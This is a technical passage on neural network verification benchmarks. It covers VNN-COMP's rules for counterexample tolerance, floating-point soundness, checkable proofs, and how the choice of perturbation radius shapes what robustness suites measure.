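A program that always answers "unsat" gets exactly half of this suite wrong. But the suite's networks have only one hidden layer, which is fully connected, so the suite can't reveal bugs in how a tool handles convolutions.

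### VeriStress-GT: hard queries that are provably robust

Troxell and colleagues wanted difficult queries whose correct answer is unsat. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, has nine methods for constructing networks together with an argument that they are robust. One of these builds pairs of ReLU units that can't both be inactive. With one input x between −0.5 and 0.5, a pair could be

z₁ = 0.1 + x and z₂ = 0.1 − x

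The values z₁ and z₂ always sum to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. The network gives the correct class a score equal to the larger of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂), and gives every other class a score of 0. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 for every x, so the network is robust.

Interval arithmetic can't prove this. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −0.4 to 0.6, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 0.6, and the intervals allow both to be 0 at once. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 0, but a proof needs a positive bound.

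The actual queries have 100 inputs and up to 128 pairs, each using a different combination of inputs. The score of the correct class is the smallest r over all pairs, so the true margin is still at least 0.1 if every pair has the numbers above. The network computes the larger of a and b as b + ReLU(a − b), and the smaller as a − ReLU(a − b). Interval bounds put each r between 0 and 1.2. If the network takes the minimum one pair at a time, the lower bound drops by 1.2 with every pair after the first and reaches −152.4 at 128 pairs. A verifier therefore has to relate the two units of a pair to each other or split many times. PyRAT proved all 14 queries of this type, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two. Nnenum did not support these networks.

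Troxell and colleagues ran the five verifiers on 225 queries with a limit of 600 seconds each:

| Verifier | Unsat (correct) | Sat (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the eight false sat claims to numerical tolerance. For some of these queries, they had computed the network's critical radius with an exact optimisation method and set ε to 0.999 times that radius. Suppose the critical radius is 0.01 and the margin falls by 1 for each unit of distance. The margin at the edge of the ε-ball is then 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, and a tool that treats any margin below 0.0001 as zero will report a violation.

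The labels are not equally secure. For 172 queries, Troxell and colleagues give a mathematical proof that applies to the construction. Another 31 depend on the computed critical radius, and therefore on an optimisation solver that uses floating-point numbers. The remaining 22 use polynomial networks. For these, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically from 50 random starts for a point where the margin is zero, and kept the query if they found none. Failing to find such a point does not prove that none exists. One or more verifiers later proved 16 of the 22, leaving six unproved.

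The correct answer to all 225 queries is unsat, so a program that always answers "unsat" would get a perfect score. The suite measures how well a tool proves true properties, but it can't reveal a false proof. Troxell and colleagues found a false proof only when they separately tested networks with ε above the critical radius.

The bug affected properties with several alternatives. A ten-class network has nine ways to violate robustness, one for each wrong class that could overtake the right one. The correct answer is sat if any of the nine is possible and unsat otherwise. One routine in the verifier seems to have returned only the result for the last alternative it checked. If class 3 could overtake the right class but the last class on the list could not, it would wrongly answer unsat. The paper withholds the tool's name for anonymous review and reports that the developers have fixed the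 bug.

### When a counterexample depends on the machine

Replaying a counterexample does not always settle whether it is valid. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the VNN-COMP organisers, while preparing the 2025 results, had found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

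The organisers therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly when they replayed it. The other allowed an error of 10⁻⁶, which added hundreds of wrong results:

| Tool | Wrong results, exact check | Wrong results, 10⁻⁶ allowed | Unsat credited, exact check | Unsat credited, 10⁻⁶ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
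| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

For every tool, the number of wrong results rose by as much as the number of credited unsat answers fell, because the tolerance admitted more counterexamples, which refuted unsat answers previously counted as correct. NNV fell from 796.4 points to 697.3 and lost fifth place to nnenum. Nnenum's answers were unaffected, but its score rose from 740.3 to 740.8 because the competition scales scores on each suite relative to the best tool's score.

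It is hard to say how many of SobolBox's 382 additional errors were real. SobolBox infers unsat from samples, so it is likely to miss counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and nnenum lost none of their unsat answers, which also suggests that the problem lay mostly with SobolBox. But this evidence is weak, because a tool that starts by searching for counterexamples stops once it finds an input it accepts as one, and never tries to prove the property.

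A tolerance can also make a true property look false. For the network 1 − |x| at radius 0.9999995, the smallest margin is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the property holds. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input x = 0.9999995 still counts as a counterexample, and a verifier that correctly proves the property is marked wrong.

### The 2026 rule

For 2026 the organisers separated the check on the input from the check on the output. The submitted input must satisfy the query's constraints exactly. They then run it on a CPU with fixed software versions and sort the result into one of three classes:

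| Output in the replay | Points for the sat answer | Refutes other tools' unsat answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ | 10 | No |
| Misses by more | −150 | No |

This fixes the tolerance's worst fault, since a near miss can no longer cause a correct proof to be counted as an error. It also protects tools whose valid counterexamples fail narrowly because of rounding in the replay.

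The drawback is that two contradictory answers can both earn full points. At radius 0.99995, the network 1 − |x| is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.00005. A tool that proves robustness gets 10 points, but so does one that answers sat and submits x = 0.99995. A falsifier could exploit the rule by stopping as soon as the margin falls below 0.0001.

The 10⁻⁴ tolerance is also absolute, so its effect depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 0.0001 doesn't change any classification, but every margin that was 1 or less then falls within the tolerance.

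Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run uses finite precision, so other software could still classify a borderline input differently. The organisers also replay each counterexample on the type of machine that the tool's team chose from three options. The rule makes the results reproducible, but it doesn't settle the network's true output for a borderline input.

NeuralSAT's wrong results rose to 94 under the new rule. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code, so if that is accurate, the increase comes from the new queries and the new rule. SobolBox had only two wrong results, but it had far fewer credited unsat answers than the year before (204).

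### Rounding errors in proofs

Rounding errors can also affect unsat answers, and replaying counterexamples doesn't detect them. A verifier that uses floating-point arithmetic can compute a lower bound slightly above the true minimum. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound with respect to floating-point error, but in 2026 they limit that claim to runs on a CPU. The tool competed that year on a machine with a graphics processor.

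Even a flawless proof about real numbers may not apply to the program that someone deploys. This contrived network has one input between −1 and 1:

a = ReLU(x + 100,000,000)

b = a − 100,000,000

m = 0.5 − x + b

In real arithmetic, b equals x, so the margin is always 0.5 and the correct answer is unsat. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding x has no effect. Then b is 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is negative for every x above 0.5. If the reference run evaluated the steps in this order, x = 1 would be a valid counterexample under the 2026 rule, and the tool that correctly proved unsat in real arithmetic would lose 150 points.

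Manino and colleagues give a more natural example, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|). It never decreases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. They cite earlier research in which such discrepancies were large enough to invalidate many verifiers' safety proofs. They also point out that the ONNX format omits many implementation details, such as the order of operations, so a tool that reads only the ONNX file can't account for them.

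The alternative is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues compiled 912 queries written in C, each with a known answer, and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. On average, the tools gave correct answers to 11% and incorrect answers to 3%. These verifiers are therefore not yet a practical replacement, even for networks of at most 170,000 parameters.

Very small networks can be tested on every possible input because computers store numbers with finite precision. Some of the C queries use networks with a single input between −2 and 3. That range contains about 2.15 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers, and Manino and colleagues ran the networks on all of them to establish the answers. With two inputs, this would take more than 10¹⁸ runs.

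### Proofs that a second program can check

One safeguard that takes little compute is to run the network on sample inputs and check that each value lies within the bounds the verifier computed for it, as the 2026 entrant ACT does. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug, but the samples can miss bugs.

A better solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a small independent program can check. For the network 1 − |x| at radius 0.8, a proof of unsat could split the input range at x = 0 and derive a contradiction in each half. For x ≥ 0, a counterexample would need 1 − x ≤ 0, while the query requires x ≤ 0.8. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≤ 0.8, which is false. The other half works the same way.

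For a larger network, the proof is a tree of such splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers for the remaining inequalities, which make them add up to a contradiction. The checker must confirm that the branches cover every case and that the sums are right. It can do this in exact fractions, without any information about how the verifier found the proof. This check would also have caught the bug with several alternatives, because the proof would have had no valid branch for the class that could overtake the right one. It would not help with the 100-million network, because that network's proof is correct in real-number arithmetic.

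The size of a proof depends mainly on the number of branches. Reluplex's 1.5 million splits on the clear-of-conflict property come to about 37,000 for each of the 41 networks. If each branch required 1,000 multipliers of eight bytes, one proof would take up roughly 300 megabytes. That is manageable, but the ACAS Xu networks are very small, and larger networks could need much larger proofs. Tools that run on graphics processors also introduce rounding errors into the multipliers, so a sum that barely gives a contradiction in 32-bit arithmetic may fail an exact check.

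Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs of unsat results a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. They cite three papers on generating proofs, including one by NeuralSAT's developers. None of the 13 tool descriptions in their report mentions proof output. NNV and n2v also include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees, for which no such proof exists.

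## What justifies a perturbation radius?

A proof covers only the radius in the query, even if a second program has checked it, so its value depends on what that radius represents. Ideally, the ball around an input contains the changes that could really happen and should not change the network's answer, such as sensor noise or an attacker's edits. In practice, most radii come from earlier papers that give little explanation for the choice.

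### Where the usual values came from

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. The paper's first justification for the size of ε is that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes.

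For MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they used a radius of 0.25 and justified it differently. Nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink, so they expected a classifier to tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5 (0.25 in either direction), and they added that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. A classifier with no hidden layers got 99.9% of these images wrong. They also attacked CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.1 but gave no reason for that number.

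*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a study of training networks against PGD, uses the values 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. Its main text doesn't explain either number and gives only the general aim that the allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity between images. The 0.3 may be Goodfellow's 0.25 rounded up, but that is a guess.

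Research on provable robustness settled on smaller values. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks with provable guarantees at 0.1 on MNIST, 0.05 on human activity data and 0.01 on photographs of house numbers. Again the main text gives no reasons for these radii. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) extended the method to CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. It appeals to convention for 8/255, describing it as the usual amount in empirical work. At 2/255 it compares its results with an earlier bound by Dvijotham and colleagues, so that value was already in use.

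The results in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* suggest why the smaller values caught on. These are its figures for a large network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset and radius | Error on unaltered images | Proven upper limit on error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.33% | 78.22% |

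A network that misclassifies 71% of ordinary photographs is hardly worth verifying. The most plausible explanation for 0.1 and 2/255 is that provable methods still gave usable networks at those radii, though this is an inference that neither paper states. Training for the larger radius, 8/255, still reduces accuracy. For the Challenging Certified Training suite, Ladner and colleagues list a wide CIFAR-10 network trained for 2/255 that classifies 85% of unaltered images correctly, and one trained for 8/255 that classifies 58% correctly.

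### Norm and scale

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) uses an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST, 12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 radius only makes sense on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, where it equals 12/255, or about 0.047, of the full range. If the ImageNet pixels run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet radii are almost the same.

Many networks also take standardised inputs, which means that someone has subtracted the average pixel value and divided by the standard deviation s. The subtraction doesn't affect distances, but the division turns a radius of ε into ε/s. With s = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, which is roughly right for CIFAR-10, the conversions are:

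| Pixels from 0 to 255 | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Standardised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

A radius reported only as "0.031" could be either of the two standard CIFAR-10 radii, which differ by a factor of four. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, a single pixel radius also becomes a different radius for each channel after normalisation. Goodfellow and colleagues' radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 needs converting to the pixel scale, because they applied it to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the preprocessing had only rescaled the pixels, 0.1 would correspond to about 13/255.

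A VNN-LIB file avoids the ambiguity because it lists a lower and an upper limit for every input. Whoever generates the file still has to get the conversion right and decide whether to clip the ball to the range 0 to 1. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so without clipping, a verifier may return a counterexample with negative brightness, which is not an image.

The choice of norm matters at least as much as the scale. Changing each of n pixel values by ε gives an ℓ2 distance of ε√n, which is about 55ε for CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* also includes tests with an ℓ2 radius of 127 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, that allows a change of only 2.3 levels per value, compared with 12 under the ℓ∞ radius. On MNIST the ℓ2 radius is 3, which allows about 0.11 per pixel, compared with 0.3 under ℓ∞. Unsurprisingly, the attack in these tests, a noisy version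 of the fast gradient sign method, did much worse in ℓ2 on both datasets. However, the ℓ2 radius of 127 allows a single value to change by 127 levels, well above the ℓ∞ limit of 12.

A robustness proof in one norm guarantees little in another. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.3 lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, so a proof for the ℓ∞ ball also covers the ℓ2 ball, but 0.3 is only a tenth of the ℓ2 radius of 3 mentioned earlier. Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST network kept fairly good accuracy against PGD at ℓ2 radii up to 4.5. But *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes an ℓ∞-robust network as highly susceptible to ℓ2 changes, a weakness that PGD may have missed.

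### Sensor error and physical tolerance

The storage argument supports only radii below 1/255, where verification is almost pointless for 8-bit images. Two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the original is the only 8-bit image in the ball, and running the network once answers the query. At a radius of 1/255, most pixel values can take three levels, so a 32×32 colour image has up to 3^3072 variants.

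Measured noise could justify a larger radius. If a camera adds independent, normally distributed noise to each value, with a standard deviation of one level, a single value changes by more than five levels about 6 times in 10 million. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image therefore stay within 5/255 about 99.8% of the time. A proof at that radius would cover nearly every noisy version of the image.

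A counterexample at that radius would be less informative to the user, because noise rarely lines up with the worst direction. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation of radius ε shifts the output by εmn. If the weights all have size m and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is only εm√n, which is about 55 times smaller for 3,072 inputs.

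Few VNN-COMP suites derive a radius from measurements like this. The Collins Aerospace suite on component lifetimes is a natural candidate, since its inputs are sensor readings over time. Its robustness queries change between 2 and 16 of these readings by 5% to 40%, but the proposers' description does not relate these percentages to any sensor's error. The power-grid suite's proposers acknowledge that their changes to the electrical load do not exactly match physical laws.

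MetaRoom, a suite about recognising indoor objects, states its radius in physical units. The camera moves by up to about 0.00001 metres along one axis or turns by up to about 0.00025 degrees. MetaRoom uses a dense 3D model of the room to compute the image at each camera position, then takes the lowest and highest value of each pixel, which gives a box in 5,376 dimensions. A proof for the whole box covers every camera position in the range. But a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces, because the box lets pixels vary independently when in reality they change together.

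The units make it easy to see how small the radius is. Ten micrometres is roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair, and a camera on a moving robot surely shakes by more than that. Ladner and colleagues repeat the proposers' description of these radii as "tiny" but give no reason for the values. Presumably larger movements would produce boxes too big to verify. Many such proofs together could still be useful, since 1,000 of these ranges placed end to end would cover two centimetres.

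### What people notice

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the ε of the fast gradient sign method as small enough to be undetectable. This can't apply to an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, which may turn a black background visibly grey. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that people could still read the digits. Legibility allows much larger changes than undetectability, and it is the more relevant standard for a classifier, whose answer should stay the same as long as the digit does.

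Neither standard fits an ℓ∞ ball well. If a white stroke on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels at its edge change by nearly 1, though a viewer would hardly notice. No sensible ℓ∞ radius on MNIST is large enough to include that shift. Wong and Kolter make a similar point about their own guarantees, citing earlier work that fooled image classifiers with simple rotations and translations.

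The ball also includes large changes that are trivial to undo. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 restores a black pixel (0) that has risen to 0.3 and a white pixel (1) that has fallen to 0.7. Wong and Kolter call this rounding a reasonable defence on MNIST. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* reports that the ℓ∞-robust network did not perform much better than rounding. So a proof at radius 0.3 on MNIST may show little more than that the network has learned to round.

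The safeNLP suite bases the allowed set directly on meaning by drawing boxes around the vectors of reworded sentences. Its proposers altered characters and words, and had the language model Vicuna rephrase whole sentences. Meaning is a better starting point than an arbitrary radius, but using a box creates difficulties. Anyone can check the reworded sentences by running the network on them, so a proof adds something only for other rewordings whose vectors fall inside the box, and it doesn't show how many do. A counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces. The size of the box also depends on how many rewordings the proposers generated, since each extra one can enlarge the box but not shrink it.

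### Distance between classes

The data put an upper limit on the radius. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart and ε is at least d/2, the ε-balls around them both contain their midpoint. The network can't assign the midpoint to both classes, so at least one of the two robustness properties is false. Two MNIST images of different digits almost always have a pixel that is ink in one and blank in the other, so d is usually close to 1 and the limit close to 0.5.

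For pixels between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 is too large whatever the dataset. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. They use this to dispute an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. With ten equally common classes, the true accuracy under attack can't be above 10%, because the network must assign the grey image to a single class. The earlier paper had tested only with the fast gradient sign method, which was too weak to reveal the problem.

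The smallest distance d between two images with different labels can show that a radius is too large, but not that a smaller one is appropriate. Balls of radius less than d/2 around differently labelled images don't overlap, but each may still contain images that a person would label differently from the one at its centre. The measured d also depends on the sample. Adding images can lower it but never raise it, and one mislabelled near-duplicate can bring it close to 0.

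### Attackers and training

Security is the usual motive for worst-case guarantees, but it is hard to describe an attacker who can change every pixel by up to eight levels and no more. An attacker who can edit the image file can usually change it as much as they like, and one who has to act in front of the camera can make large changes to a small part of the picture. Wong and Kolter mention earlier research that broke face recognition with specially made glasses, which change the image too much to fall within any small ℓ∞ ball. A limit on every pixel makes more sense if a human moderator checks the images, but then the radius depends on what the moderator would notice.

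Some suites reuse the radius from training, as the Challenging Certified Training suite does for all six of its networks. This is a sensible way to test whether the training worked, but it can't show that the radius is appropriate, because the training radius usually comes from the same convention and training shapes the network around it. For Wong and Kolter's standard MNIST network, the provable distance from correctly classified images to the nearest change of class was around 0.007. Training at a radius of 0.1 raised it to about 0.1, as they expected. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network drops sharply soon after the 0.3 it was trained for, so a good result at 0.3 doesn't show that the network is robust at 0.35.

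### The case for convention

Without an agreed account of what attackers can do, a shared radius at least makes papers comparable. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* used the same CIFAR-10 radius as earlier work, 2/255, so it could report that the proven limit on error had fallen from 80% to 46%, or to 36% with several networks in sequence. A convention also makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever radius makes their method look best. König says he chose his main radius, 0.012, because it is above 1/255 and close to commonly used values. A radius about 20 times as large would be acceptable on MNIST under Goodfellow and colleagues' argument.

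This defence works better for training methods than for verifiers. Two training papers produce different networks, which need a common radius to be compared. Verifiers can run on the same query files, so the comparison is fair at any radius, even an arbitrary one like the 0.01 in the 2020 study of RnnVerify, a verifier for recurrent networks.

Verification suites don't follow the convention closely. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes three suites with norm-bounded changes to MNIST images. Together they use seven radii (0.004, 0.012, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05), but not 0.1 or 0.3.

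The smallest of these comes from a suite whose stated purpose was to include pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values. Its proposers set radii of 0.02 and 0.04 for a network that averages the values, but 0.004 for one that takes their maximum, without giving a reason. They probably reduced the radius to keep the queries solvable, because averaging is linear and therefore easy to bound, whereas a maximum can require a verifier to consider several cases. They also allowed seven minutes per query for the maximum network and five for the other, which fits this explanation. Other proposers that year said they had chosen radii for difficulty. But both pooling networks classify handwritten digits, so the task itself doesn't justify different radii.

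The paper proposing the traffic-sign suite gives no reason for its radii of 1 to 15 either. If the pixels run from 0 to 255, these radii are 0.4% to 6% of the brightness range. Testing several radii for each image makes each choice less important, because someone who knows their own camera's tolerance can look up the result for the nearest radius. However, nine images are too few for a reliable answer.

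## How does the radius change what a benchmark measures?

As the radius grows, a network can lose robustness at an input but never regain it. Each pair of network and input therefore has a single critical radius, below which every query is unsat and at or above which every query is sat.

Whoever picks a query's radius also determines its correct answer, usually without knowing it, and largely determines how long the query will take.

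### Why the hard queries lie near the critical radius

Far below the critical radius, proofs tend to be quick. The smallest margin is still large, and most hidden units can't change sign within such a small ball, so bounding loses little precision and one pass of bound propagation is often enough. Far above the critical radius, counterexamples usually take up much of the ball, and PGD reaches one from almost any starting point.

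Near the critical radius, neither shortcut works. Let M(ε) be the smallest margin in the ball of radius ε. Suppose the verifier's first bound lies 1 below M(ε), and each level of splitting halves this gap but doubles the number of subproblems. The proof is complete once the gap is smaller than M(ε):

| Smallest margin M(ε) | Levels of splitting | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 16 |
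| 0.001 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 0.00001 | 17 | 131,072 |

Real verifiers do better than this because they drop a subproblem as soon as its bound is positive. The amount of computation still tends to rise steeply as the margin shrinks. Just above the critical radius, the counterexamples may fill only a tiny part of the ball, like the two slivers for the network 1 − |x| at radius 1.001. If a falsifier misses them, the verifier has to split here too.

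In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a search over radii that shows how common timeouts can be. Warm-starting means reusing the search tree and bounds from a solved query to speed up a similar one. To find queries for this, they first ran SYMPHONY, an open-source integer-programming solver, on 10 MNIST images and three small networks. They tried 20 radii between 0.001 and 0.4, spaced 0.02 apart, with a limit of one hour per query. Then they moved up from the largest radius with a proof and down from the smallest with a counterexample, in steps of 0.002, until the solver timed out.

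| Network | Unsat | Sat | Error | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 2 | 144 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 1 | 138 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| Total | 285 | 36 | 3 | 474 |

Of the 798 queries, 59% timed out. The paper reports that timeouts were particularly common where the answer changes from unsat to sat, but this can't explain all of them. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) measured critical radii for the same 256x4 network with a dedicated verifier and found an average of 0.067 on test images. Half of the 20 radii in the warm-starting search are above 0.2, about three times that average. If the ten images are typical, nearly all the queries at those radii should be sat, yet SYMPHONY found no counterexample for this network at any radius.

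The warm-starting paper's explanation is that SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver, has no built-in adversarial attack. An attack such as PGD would probably have settled most of these queries within seconds. The radii at which queries are hard therefore depend on the tool as well as on the critical radius. For a solver without a falsifier, queries can remain hard at radii far above the critical one.

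SYMPHONY started from the nearest radius it had already solved and decided 191 of the queries that had timed out. Its average time ranged from 341 to 877 seconds, depending on the network.

### One radius for every image

Critical radii vary from image to image, so a single radius will be far too small to challenge a verifier on some images and far too large on others. The α,β-CROWN team published figures that show this for two CIFAR-10 networks in its 2021 suite. It ran PGD and plain CROWN on both networks at two radii, and Bak and colleagues give the accuracy that each method left or proved. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of test images that neither method settles:

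| Network and radius | Misclassified or broken by PGD | Proved by CROWN | Settled by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B, 1/255 | 37.8% | 57.2% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-2B, 2/255 | 45.2% | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| ResNet-4B, 1/255 | 30.3% | 23.3% | 46.5% |
| ResNet-4B, 2/255 | 38.6% | 0.2% | 61.2% |

On ResNet-2B, only about one image in 20 needs anything beyond these two basic methods at a radius of 1/255, but more than one in four does at 2/255. On ResNet-4B at 2/255, plain CROWN proves almost nothing. The team chose 2/255 for ResNet-2B and 1/255 for ResNet-4B to make the queries suitably difficult. This is sensible for comparing tools, but because the radii differ, the competition results can't show which network is more robust.

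A fixed radius can also result in nearly all the decided queries being proved or nearly all being falsified. Another 2021 suite used radii of 0.012 and 0.024 on three CIFAR-10 networks. α,β-CROWN found 52 counterexamples and proved one query, and no other tool proved any, so the suite in effect measured how well the tools found counterexamples.

The same thing probably happened in the study by König, who used a radius of 0.012 on both datasets and got mostly unsat answers on MNIST but mostly sat answers on CIFAR-10. On 12 of the MNIST networks common in the literature, the average critical radius on test images is between 0.027 and 0.068, well above 0.012. On CIFAR-10, verifiers found counterexamples for 2,262 of the 2,500 queries on ReLU networks, so the critical radius for those queries was 0.012 or less.

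Changing the radius can reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose six images have critical radii of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. Tool P has tight bounds and a weak falsifier, so it proves robustness up to 0.9 times an image's critical radius but finds counterexamples only from twice that radius upwards. Tool Q has loose bounds and a good falsifier, so it proves robustness only up to 0.4 times the critical radius but finds counterexamples from 1.1 times upwards.

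| Radius for all six images | P: proofs + counterexamples | Q: proofs + counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 0.025 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 0.058 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| 0.15 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 |

At 0.003 and 0.15, the suite can't tell the tools apart. At 0.025 P wins by three queries, and at 0.058 Q does.

### OVAL21: a separate radius for each image

OVAL21, a suite in the 2021 and 2022 competitions, gives every query its own radius. Its proposers argue that a common radius produces some queries that every method verifies easily and others that no method can verify in a reasonable time. The suite has three CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness at 2/255, with ten correctly classified images for each. The proposers set the radius for each image and network as follows:

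1. A binary search between 0 and 16/255 finds the largest radius at which a popular iterative attack still fails.
2. Another binary search finds the smallest radius at which bounds from a standard convex relaxation fail to prove robustness.
3. The smaller of these two radii is ε_lb and the larger is ε_ub. The query uses

ε = ⅓ ε_lb + ⅔ ε_ub

For the network 1 − |x|, plain interval bounds fail from 0.5 and an attack fails until the radius reaches 1. The rule then gives ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 1 ≈ 0.83. At that radius neither the interval bound nor the attack settles the query, so a tool needs tighter bounds or a split. (The proposers give the tolerance of both searches as 0.1. They presumably mean the 0–255 pixel scale, because the whole search range is only 0.063 wide on the 0–1 scale.)

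The critical radius must lie between ε_lb and ε_ub, give or take the tolerance. If it were equally likely to be anywhere in that interval, two thirds of the queries would be sat. But Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, report that α,β-CROWN proved 25 of the 30 queries robust and found a counterexample for one. For those 25 queries, the critical radius lay in the top third of the interval, so the attack had come much closer to it than the bounds had. OVAL21 is therefore almost entirely a test of proving robustness.

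Attacks are not always so accurate. Two other suites that year, each with 72 queries on one residual network, set the radius to 0.7 times the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. In one of them, three tools each still found 12 counterexamples, so the attack had overestimated the critical radius for those images by at least 43%.

The quality of the attack can determine which tool ranks first. If the bounds in the search start to fail at 0.5 times the critical radius and the attack fails only up to the critical radius, the rule puts every query at 0.83 times the critical radius, where tool P decides all six queries and tool Q none. With the same bounds, a weaker attack that fails up to 1.5 times the critical radius moves every query to 1.17 times the critical radius, where Q decides all six and P none. Such a rule makes differences between tools larger, but it doesn't make the comparison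 neutral.

The 2022 competition also included an MNIST suite with two fixed radii, 0.03 and 0.05, for every image. These are the numbers of queries that four tools decided on each:

| Tool | MNIST, fixed radii (90 queries) | OVAL21 (30 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 84 (93%) | 26 (87%) |
| MN-BaB | 71 (79%) | 20 (67%) |
| VeriNet | 71 (79%) | 18 (60%) |
| nnenum | 59 (66%) | 4 (13%) |

The tools' results differ much more on OVAL21 than on the MNIST suite. The radii may not explain the whole difference, because the networks are convolutional in OVAL21 and fully connected in the MNIST suite.

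A suite calibrated this way also becomes easier as tools improve. α,β-CROWN decided 14 of the OVAL21 queries in 2021 and 26 in 2022. By then it had a new method for tightening its bounds, and it used a commercial solver, IBM CPLEX, specifically for this suite. The available hardware had also changed, so the increase isn't due to better algorithms alone. Keeping the suite equally hard would still require repeating the searches with stronger bounds.

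Researchers can use OVAL21 to compare tools, but its totals don't measure how robust the networks are. The 25 proofs do not mean that the networks are robust on 83% of images. If someone retrained a network so that ε_lb and ε_ub doubled for every image, the radius of every query would also double, and the number of proofs might not change. Each proof gives a lower bound on one image's critical radius, but a paper that reports only the total leaves these bounds out.

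### Measuring the critical radius itself

Another option is to measure the critical radius of every image and report how the values are distributed. The 2025 study by Bosman and colleagues did this for 12 conventionally trained, fully connected MNIST networks. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped any that the network misclassified, leaving 2,301 network-image pairs in total. The 200 candidate radii ran from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and each query had a limit of one CPU hour.

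Binary search makes this practical, because eight queries are enough in theory to find where the result changes from unsat to sat among 200 radii. After a timeout, however, it is unclear which half of the range to search next. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran several queries at once. With two queries, the search starts at about one third and two thirds of the range. If the smaller radius is sat, the larger must be too, so the program cancels the larger radius's query. It likewise cancels the smaller radius's query if the larger is unsat.

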